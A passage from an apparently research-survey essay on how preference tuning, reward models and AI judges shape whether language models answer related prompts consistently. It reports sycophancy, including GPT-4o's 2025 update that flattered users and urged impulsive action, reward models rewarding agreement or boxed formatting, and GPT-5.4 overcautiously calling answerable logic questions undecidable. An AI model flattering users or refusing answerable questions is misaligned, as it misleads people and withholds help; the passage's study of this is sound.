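Agreement across many prompts also requires very high accuracy on each. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time on each of ten wordings will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. With a hundred wordings, the figure is about 13%. Being right on one wording also doesn't guarantee being right on the next. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of logic questions correctly in their basic form, but was consistent across all reformulations of a question only 60.3% of the time.

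The argument is strongest when several answers are acceptable but the model should choose the same one each time. Suppose a teacher uses a model to mark essays, and a borderline essay could fairly get a B or a C. Raters who see either mark find it reasonable, so their ratings favor neither. Yet two students who hand in equally good essays should get the same mark. The developer can solve this by adopting a convention, such as always giving the lower mark, and rewarding it everywhere. Like a rule to drive on the left, the convention works because it applies to everyone, but someone has to notice that one is needed.

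Other questions have a right answer that nobody can easily check. Whether training makes the model's answers agree then depends on whether raters and reward models favour compatible answers across prompts, which the objective does not require. A developer could easily miss inconsistent answers because, as *WildReward* notes, most tests of reward models examine how they rank responses to a single query.

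### Judges who see more than one answer

The first step of the argument describes standard practice well. Lambert calls this practice the "bandit" view, after the slot machines in a classic problem of choice under uncertainty. Developers don't have to work this way, however, and can show a judge several responses at once.

What matters is what the judge's verdict records. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues saw up to nine responses together, but all nine answered the same prompt. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed judges two different prompts with one response each, and asked which response better answered its own prompt. They trained on these verdicts with the following loss, averaged over comparisons:

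$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w, y_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w, y_w)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l, y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l, y_l)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta(x, y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a prompt and its response together, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets depends on only one prompt and its response, so the expression is still a difference between two separate scores. The method beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points in comparisons of summaries and by 3.3 in dialogue, so such verdicts can improve quality, but they do not indicate whether the two answers agree.

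To record a contradiction, the judge would have to compare sets of answers, for instance "7" and "no, it is 7" against "7" and "yes". A reward model trained on these comparisons would score each set as a whole, and that score need not be a sum of scores for the individual answers. The reward would then depend on how the answers relate to one another, and the first step of the argument would no longer hold.

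A developer can also use one answer to set the reward for another. Liu and colleagues reward a response according to how likely the frozen starting model is to give the same response, translated, when it receives the prompt in another language. Because the starting model never changes, this reward depends on only one prompt and one response during training. With equal weights and exact translation, the best policy is

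$$\pi^*(y \mid x_1) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_1)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x_2)$$

where $x_2$ and $y'$ are the translations of $x_1$ and $y$, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Swapping the two languages gives the same product, so the model's distributions for the two prompts become identical.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the method would also work for paraphrases. In the running example, the model answers 7 to the plain question 95% of the time, but supports 7 only 20% of the time when the user mentions 14. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for 7 and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for 14. After these are scaled to sum to 1, both prompts get 7 with a probability of 83%, and the chance that their answers agree rises from 23% to 71%.

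This doesn't contradict the proof, because the starting model's answers determine in advance that the reward will favour 7. If that model had leaned towards 14, the reward would favour 14 just as strongly. Single-response rewards can produce agreement if someone coordinates them beforehand, but the developer must know which prompts belong together, and a consistency function needs the same information.

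### Shared weights

The proof gives least support to the third step, which moves from what the objective favours to what training does. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can have any distribution on each prompt, as if it stored them in a table. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing them to improve its answer to one prompt will usually alter its answers to others.

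In a toy example, the weights force the model to give A the same probability on both prompts. Raters prefer A by four points on the first prompt and have no preference on the second. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, the best shared probability of A is 88%, and the two answers agree 79% of the time instead of the table's 50%. If raters prefer A by four points on one prompt and B by four points on the other, the rewards cancel out, and agreement is 50% instead of 4%.

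Sharing can also make answers less consistent. Suppose the two prompts are "Does 14 divide 21?" and "Is it false that 14 divides 21?", and raters prefer the right answer to each by four points. A model with separate probabilities for the two prompts would give opposite answers, as consistency requires, 96% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that must say "yes" equally often to both.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes how such effects spread in real networks. The objective is again an average of single-response rewards over prompts. For a small training step, and leaving out the details of individual tokens, the change in the model's output on a prompt $x$ is roughly

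$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_i}\big[\,\hat r(x_i, y_i)\; K(x, x_i)\; d(y_i)\,\big]$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the training prompts, $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat r$ is the reward after the KL penalty, and $d(y_i)$ is the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. $K(x, x_i)$ measures how similar the two prompts are in the model's internal features and in how those features respond to changes in the weights. Training on one wording therefore affects the model's response to another to the extent that the two are similar in this sense.

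This similarity need not reflect how the prompts are logically related. Tomihari compared the internal features of different inputs in two small models and found average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. When features point in broadly similar directions, one part of each update raises the rewarded token more than any other, whatever the prompt. Rewarding "yes" in one conversation then tends to make "yes" more likely in others, including those where it is wrong. The effect of the other part can vary more from prompt to prompt, so the net effect on consistency is hard to predict from theory.

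Training on one subject can nevertheless improve consistency in very different ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with their consistency method on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics. The model's agreement across languages rose by 10 to 12 points in anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics. Coordinated rewards determined the targets for the training questions, but the gains in the other subjects must have come through the shared weights.

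Pres and colleagues mention a precedent against their own position. Researchers long built symmetries into neural networks, and in many settings general-purpose networks trained on more data made those designs obsolete. Consistency might likewise improve with scale, without any relational reward. They reply that their proposal builds the structure into how behaviour is evaluated and leaves the network as flexible as before. That answers the worry about rigid designs, but it doesn't show that ordinary training won't be enough.

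The proof shows that a sum of single-response rewards cannot favour agreement independently of which answer the model gives. How often a tuned model will contradict itself doesn't follow from the proof, because it depends on how far the rewards for related prompts favour compatible answers and how much training on one prompt affects answers to others. Experiments can separate these two influences by rewarding correct answers to some wordings of a question and testing the model on wordings that weren't rewarded.

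## Whether raters and reward models apply one standard

Rewarding responses one at a time makes a model's answers consistent only if the rewards clearly favour compatible answers to related prompts. A reward model can fail to do this by missing a change in the prompt that alters the right answer, or by reacting to a change that doesn't.

### Similar questions with different answers

In 2023, Shen and colleagues built a test called Contrast Instructions to check whether reward models detect a small change in the prompt that alters the right answer. For example, changing "subtractive" to "additive" in a question about the three primary colours changes the answer from cyan, magenta and yellow to red, green and blue. The researchers drew their prompts from four datasets of responses that people had ranked: answers from the website StackExchange, translations, summaries and paraphrases of tweets.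 They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were and kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, which are close in wording but differ in meaning.

Each pair has prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$ with preferred responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and the test counts how often each of these inequalities holds:

$$\text{response consistency: } r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B) \qquad \text{instruction consistency: } r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$$

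Reward models based on LLaMa-7B averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the paper's authors, deciding by majority vote on 100 items, scored 82.8% and 81.7%. The reward models agreed with human preferences on 75.6% of ordinary test pairs, so the usual test did not reveal their inconsistency.

The result for instruction consistency is less worrying than it looks, because it compares scores across prompts, and the training loss doesn't determine how those scores relate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on new comparisons, their calibration and their effect on the tuned model, rather than treating raw scores as absolute values. Response consistency compares two scores for the same prompt, so this caveat doesn't apply. A reward model that fails this test might give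 "14" as high a score for 56 and 21 as for 56 and 42, where it is correct.

Shen and colleagues raised the two figures to 57.3% and 54.1% by replacing words in the training responses with synonyms and averaging each new score with those of very similar training examples. Training directly on contrast pairs raised them to 64.2% and 62.9%. The researchers then tuned one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with one trained on contrast pairs, and had people rate their answers to 500 questions. The more consistent reward model raised average usefulness from 50.9% to 57.8%, but factuality hardly changed, at 49.1% and 50.0%. These ratings concern single answers, so they don't measure whether the second chatbot contradicted itself less.

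### Reworded questions with the same answer

For answers to agree across paraphrases, a reward model must also ignore irrelevant changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of changes that should not affect which response scores higher, such as paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. Accuracy dropped substantially, sometimes to below chance. In the mathematics questions, the correct responses always put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under a heading. Swapping these formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that some reward models had partly learned to favour boxed answers.

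Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way. Paraphrasing both the prompt and the responses lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. To make it more robust, they minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of the response $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily a difference between the two scores counts. On difficult chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across all changes fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The penalty compares two responses to one prompt, however. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments.

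Sun and colleagues favour comparing responses to different prompts, and found that such comparisons helped reward models most when the responses to each prompt were very similar. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explains that this approach assumes one underlying scale of value for all prompts. According to the paper, rankings should stay the same after a one-word change that preserves the prompt's meaning, but a reward learned on one prompt may not transfer to others if the reward changes abruptly between prompts.

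### How steady AI judges are

Many developers now use AI judges, language models that compare or grade responses by following written instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 of them to make the same decisions under differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's random variation. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, but by only 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses. Choosing between responses is the task closest to preference-based fine-tuning, although the test used only pairs on which human voters had a clear favourite.

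The order of the responses can also affect which one a model picks. In *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B picked the better response 78.6% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but picked it in both orders only 69.7% of the time.

Some judges give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Repeating the test with identical instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes mostly cancelled out. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on another 6.7% of prompts, beyond what repetition alone would explain. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in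 all 17 runs, which used eight sets of instructions.

Such random variation does limited harm by itself, because training averages over many verdicts. But if a judge prefers each of two answers half the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores, and the reward doesn't push the tuned model toward either. Yorke found most of the instability among close calls. Repeating the judgment changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the largest margins. An AI judge can therefore be fairly consistent on clear cases while applying almost no standard to borderline ones, such as the essay that could fairly get a B or a C.

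Other results suggest that some of the measured inconsistency is superficial. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open-weight models whose scores changed with the output format, and traced the differences mainly to late stages that turn a shared internal judgement into a particular format. A large judge model can also be fairly consistent. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations after a change to its instructions and output format.

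None of these newer tests repeats Contrast Instructions, so they do not show directly how much reward models have improved since 2023. The tests of AI judges vary the judge's instructions, which a developer would normally keep fixed during training. They measure how steady a judge's standard is, but not whether the judge applies it equally to two wordings of a user's question. reWordBench comes closer to testing this because it rewords the user's prompt, and even leading reward models lost accuracy on it.

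### Why raters reward agreement with the user

A reward model that applies one standard consistently can still produce contradictory answers if that standard rewards agreement with the user. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, and the reward model gives one point for a correct answer and two points for matching the user's suggestion. If the user suggests 7, that answer scores three points more than 14. If the user suggests 14, then 14 scores one point more than 7. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model answers 7 to the first user 95% of the time and to the second 27% of the time. The two users receive the same answer in only 29% of cases.

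In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a response predict human preferences. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

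They also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually received the higher score, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts.

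Besides vanity, raters may have such preferences because a well-written response persuades them when they cannot check its claims. In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed similar pairs to crowdworkers who did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

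Reward models can also learn a faulty standard from sound judgements. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that if users in the training data are often right, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this preference in three datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

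| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. But the last column shows that the standard differs greatly between datasets, perhaps because different people rated them and were given different tasks. A developer who combines such datasets trains one reward model on several standards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they did not measure how much sycophancy each dataset would cause.

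The researchers tested AI judges as a source of sycophancy. They chose 20 appealing values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude Opus write a grading guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, some with guides that promoted a value and others with guides that promoted its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to promote the opposites. The effect was small but in the same direction for all 20 values.

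Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training is a cause as well as human preferences. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, including giving more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it and more negative feedback when they said they disliked it. Two users who asked about the same argument could therefore get opposite assessments.

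### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

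The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the changes' effects.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback, and later called that decision wrong.

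OpenAI released the new version on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

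Users who gave thumbs ratings or took part in the user trial could judge whether a reply was pleasing or useful, but they could not see what the model told someone with the opposite opinion. If two users with opposite opinions both liked being told they were right, the contradictory replies would raise the average rating.

### Repairs within a response or a judge

Several recent methods make reward models more coherent. A standard reward model learns only from complete responses. In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the model to give similar scores to a partial response and the same text with one more token, especially when that token was likely to come next. With 40,000 training samples, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.8%.

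Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model's score at each token to predict the final score of the response. A standard reward model based on Qwen3 32B picked the better of two responses 60.1% of the time after reading half of each, and Nikulkov's method raised this to 88.9%. Accuracy on complete responses was almost unchanged, at 93.5% and 93.6%. The method also makes it easier to see where a response goes wrong. In one example, the score fell sharply when a list of Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8.

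Liang and colleagues' method, ConsistRM, trains an AI judge without human labels. The judge compares the same two responses eight times, writing a critique and a verdict each time. The method combines these verdicts with its conclusions about the pair from earlier training rounds to choose a provisional winner. It then rewards verdicts that pick this winner and penalises the rest, with a small bonus for critiques that resemble the others. If the evidence is evenly split, it gives no reward. For Qwen3-4B, the share of RewardBench pairs judged correctly in both orders of the responses rose from 69.7% to 74.2%.

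All three methods compare scores or verdicts for the same prompt, so none of them checks whether answers to different prompts agree. After any of these repairs, a reward model or judge could still favour "7" after the plain question and "yes" after the question that mentions 14, perhaps more reliably than before.

A developer could instead add a penalty that compares related prompts. For the plain question $x_1$ and the question that mentions 14, $x_2$, it could be

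$$\Big(\big[r(x_1, \text{“7”}) - r(x_1, \text{“14”})\big] - \big[r(x_2, \text{“no, it is 7”}) - r(x_2, \text{“yes”})\big]\Big)^2$$

This penalty compares leads rather than raw scores, so a constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out. The trained reward model would still score one response at a time, but it would favour the same answer on both prompts. However, the penalty does not measure whether that answer is right, so it would be zero for a reward model that favoured 14 by the same margin after both questions.

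## How consistent models are across related questions

A model trained on an uneven reward can still give consistent answers. Researchers can test consistency by asking the model related questions in separate conversations. In tests from 2026, leading models gave consistent answers to most short, clear questions, but did so less often when an answer needed careful logic, several facts or a choice not stated in the text. The effect of preference tuning is harder to establish because few studies compare a model just before and after it.

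### One question in five versions

CRTBench, the test that Gu and Chen published in July 2026, contains 350 families of logic questions that a model must answer with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Each family has a base question and four reformulations. In one family, the base question is whether the ground is wet, given that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining.

| Version | What the model reads | Right answer |
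|---|---|---|
| Base | A plain question about whether the ground is wet | Yes |
| Passive voice | The same question with "made wet" in place of "wet" | Yes |
| Negation flip | A question about whether the ground is not wet | No |
| Contrapositive | The base question, with the rule restated: without wet ground, there is no rain | Yes |
| Double negation | A question with two negatives: "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | Yes |

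A family of related questions counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, met this standard for 60.3% of families, although it answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly.

This measure counts a family as inconsistent if the model's answers are wrong, even when they agree with one another, as they would if it answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which got only 4 of the 350 base questions wrong but failed 139 families. In at least 135 of those families, it answered the base question correctly but gave a conflicting answer to another version. Random variation explains little of this, because Gu and Chen set the model to choose the most likely token at each step.

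Ordinary rewording caused little trouble. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and the passive version correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive. Some of the double-negation failures may have more to do with English than with logic. In everyday speech, "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" can invite the listener to agree that the ground isn't wet, so "no" is a defensible reply. The contrapositive in the example doesn't have this ambiguity, since it changes only how the question states the rule.

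Users of many reasoning models can set how much the model reasons before answering. Setting this to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling the model to think step by step, without changing the setting, raised its consistency to 61.7%.

The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of families both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it was consistent on 36 more families in three categories, 22 of them with stacked negations, but on 36 fewer in a fourth, which tests inferences with words such as "all" and "some". On the 250 questions in that fourth category, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and was wrong every time. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution.

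The caution made GPT-5.4 inconsistent as well as wrong. It failed 40 of the 50 families in the category, but for one of the five versions, it answered "undecidable" in only five families. It can therefore have given that answer to all five versions in at most five families. In the other 35 or more that it failed, it answered some versions correctly and called others undecidable. Outside this category, reasoning raised its consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

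### Separating contradiction from error

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a test that keeps the two apart. They gave models a shuffled list of statements about a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Another prompt described the same line but turned some statements round, as in "Bob is behind Amy". The right answer, yes or no, was the same for both prompts. If $R$ is the share of pairs with both answers right, $D$ the share with both wrong and $U$ the share with exactly one right, then

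$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = R + D$$

Only $U$ counts contradictions. A model with 70% accuracy may have none, if it gets both answers right in 70% of pairs and both wrong in the other 30%. It could also contradict itself in 60% of pairs, if it gets one answer right in each of those and both right in the remaining 40%.

Similar accuracy on original and reworded prompts can hide inconsistency. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 32.9% of pairs, even though it answered 70.0% of the original prompts and 72.0% of the reworded ones correctly. Its accuracy barely moved because changes from right to wrong nearly balanced changes from wrong to right.

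Reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers much more consistent for lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with agreement rising from 79.2% without reasoning to 99.4% at high effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, its answers agreed on 82.5% of pairs at low effort but only 67.0% at high effort. High effort was still more accurate, with 94.0% and 65.0% of the two kinds of prompt answered correctly, against 64.5% and 53.0% at low effort. Much of the agreement at low effort was on wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at agreement would choose the less accurate setting.

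A model can settle the question from a single statement about the person at either end, if it finds that statement, so these failures don't reveal a limit on long chains of inference. Accuracy also depended on the wording. GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% of the original prompts correctly when they used "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9% when they used "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right prompts, although "yes" was correct for only half.

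A broader but older test supports the same conclusion. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for roughly 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the question set. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent. Several of the weakest models scored almost identically, close to 25% on questions with four options, as they would if they always chose the same option number, which would make their answers consistent but useless.

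### Models from autumn 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer, much stronger models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The test has 136 families of prompts. The four prompts in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, colours or layout. Each model tried every prompt six times without tools. From the results, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would succeed on all 16 tries if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times.

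Their figures also give a direct measure of contradiction on a single prompt. The third column of the table shows the chance that four tries include both right and wrong answers, which is the chance that at least one is right minus the chance that all four are.

| Model | Right on one try | Four tries at one prompt include right and wrong | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
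| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly repeatable. When it fails a prompt, it usually fails every time, so it gets all 16 tries right far more often than the about 70% expected if its errors were scattered at random. The Claude models' figures include some refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as wrong answers.

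A model's success on one prompt does little to predict its success on related ones. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it had trouble with only one prompt and solved the other three on every try. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models evidently have the skill but apply it unevenly. This is not quite inconsistency in the sense of φ, because the prompts in a family can have different right answers, so a correct answer to one need not contradict a wrong answer to another.

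The failure rates are also higher than an ordinary user would see. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On families without images, the nine best models got all 16 tries right 83% to 97% of the time.

Reliability has improved quickly, although Pres and colleagues have doubts about what more data can achieve. The chance of getting 16 tries right rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear from the test which part of training caused the improvement.

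Variation in a model's answers is harder to interpret on open questions, because a question may have two reasonable readings or the model may have no preference between the options. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude both explanations by writing 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times, and an AI judge sorted the answers into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold together. A model that always declined to answer would count as holding one position.

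The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models that they tested kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. To measure the spread, the researchers computed

$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers that take position $k$. This gives 2 for a model that divides its answers equally between two positions. The leading models averaged about 1.06. They also did very well on 20 factual questions that the researchers asked neutrally, with a promised reward and with a threatened punishment. Graham and colleagues stress that they built the test to register only glaring incoherence, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

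### Direct answers and answers in steps

Questions that combine several facts are more demanding. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, compared a model's direct answers to such questions with the answers it reached in steps. For example, to answer "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" in steps, the model lists the founding members, names their capitals, then picks the northernmost. The researchers sent each step as a separate request, without the original question, and filled in the model's earlier answers where needed. They had checked every set of steps by hand, so a disagreement between the two final answers had to come from the model's knowledge or reasoning rather than from faulty steps.

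In tests of nine models on 1,433 questions from six collections, larger models' direct and stepwise answers agreed more often. But even among the most accurate models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, the hardest collection. GPT-5.1's stepwise answers were less accurate than its direct ones in five of the six collections, so working in steps didn't simply correct the direct answers.

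Madhwal and colleagues attribute the disagreements to guessing. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but a guess can change from one attempt to the next. In some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers came from pairs that agreed more than 50 times as often as from pairs that disagreed. That ratio partly reflects how common agreement is, since it would be 19 if 95% of all pairs agreed and agreement had nothing to do with accuracy. As stronger evidence, replacing the direct answer with "I don't know" whenever the two answers differed picked out errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. *Is This Your Final Answer?* similarly reports that, across 26 models, answers were more likely to be right if irrelevant context changed them less.

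Models also depart from rules they have stated themselves. In *PotARCin* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to infer the rule behind a grid puzzle, write it as a program, and apply it in other tasks, such as judging whether a given grid fitted the rule. Depending on the model and the task, their answers matched their own programs in 75% to 94% of cases on one set of puzzles and 30% to 68% on another. In some of the mismatches, the program was wrong but the model still solved the task correctly. These cases are still failures of what Pres and colleagues call meta-level consistency, because the rule the model stated doesn't match how it applied the rule.

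### Hidden choices and working habits

Other models also kept changing their secret number in Luo and colleagues' guessing game, as GPT-4o did, and most changed it at least once in nearly every game. ByteDance's Seed-1.6, the steadiest model, changed its number at 17% of turns, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so at every turn. When the models chose among things such as animals instead of numbers, the rate fell to 23% for GPT-4o and 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may be because a meaningful choice is easier to reconstruct from the conversation than an arbitrary number.

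Reasoning made DeepSeek-v3.1 change its hidden choice more often when the choice was a number (54%, up from 38%) but less often when it was a thing (27%, down from 38%). Luo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for each number close to their starting values. The number then changed at 14% of turns instead of 37%, but the AI judge still found contradictions between the model's answers in every game, so keeping a hidden choice stable is a separate skill from answering truthfully about it. A developer can more simply avoid relying on a hidden choice by putting the choice into the model's context, where later answers can draw on it.

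An agent is a model that carries out a long task by issuing commands and reading the results. It may be consistent in how it works as well as in its answers. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 attempts by six agent systems to fix software faults. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and the share of steps spent searching files, and trained a classifier to predict success from these features. They then measured how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Two attempts count as similar if the same features moved the predictions in the same directions, and the highest possible similarity is 1.

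| Agent | Repeated attempts at one task | Attempts at different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.807 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.564 | 0.766 |
| Llama-405B | 0.348 | 0.071 |

Llama-405B behaved somewhat similarly when it retried a task, but its behaviour on one task hardly resembled its behaviour on another. This inconsistency was not apparent from its success rate, because it fixed 26% of the faults, about as many as GPT-4o, which scored 0.814 for consistency across tasks.

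This evidence is weaker than the rest. All the Llama agents used the same supporting software, which may explain part of the gap, and the gap disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly. Different faults may also require different methods, and two methods can't contradict each other the way two answers can. Still, the result shows that a developer who reruns one task many times may learn little about how the agent will behave on the next task.

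### Base models and tuned models

None of these tests compares the same model before and after preference tuning, so they can't show whether tuning raised or lowered consistency. In 2024, Moore and colleagues compared several tuned models with their base models. Their dataset, ValueConsistency, has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how well a model's answers agreed across paraphrases of a question, questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations.

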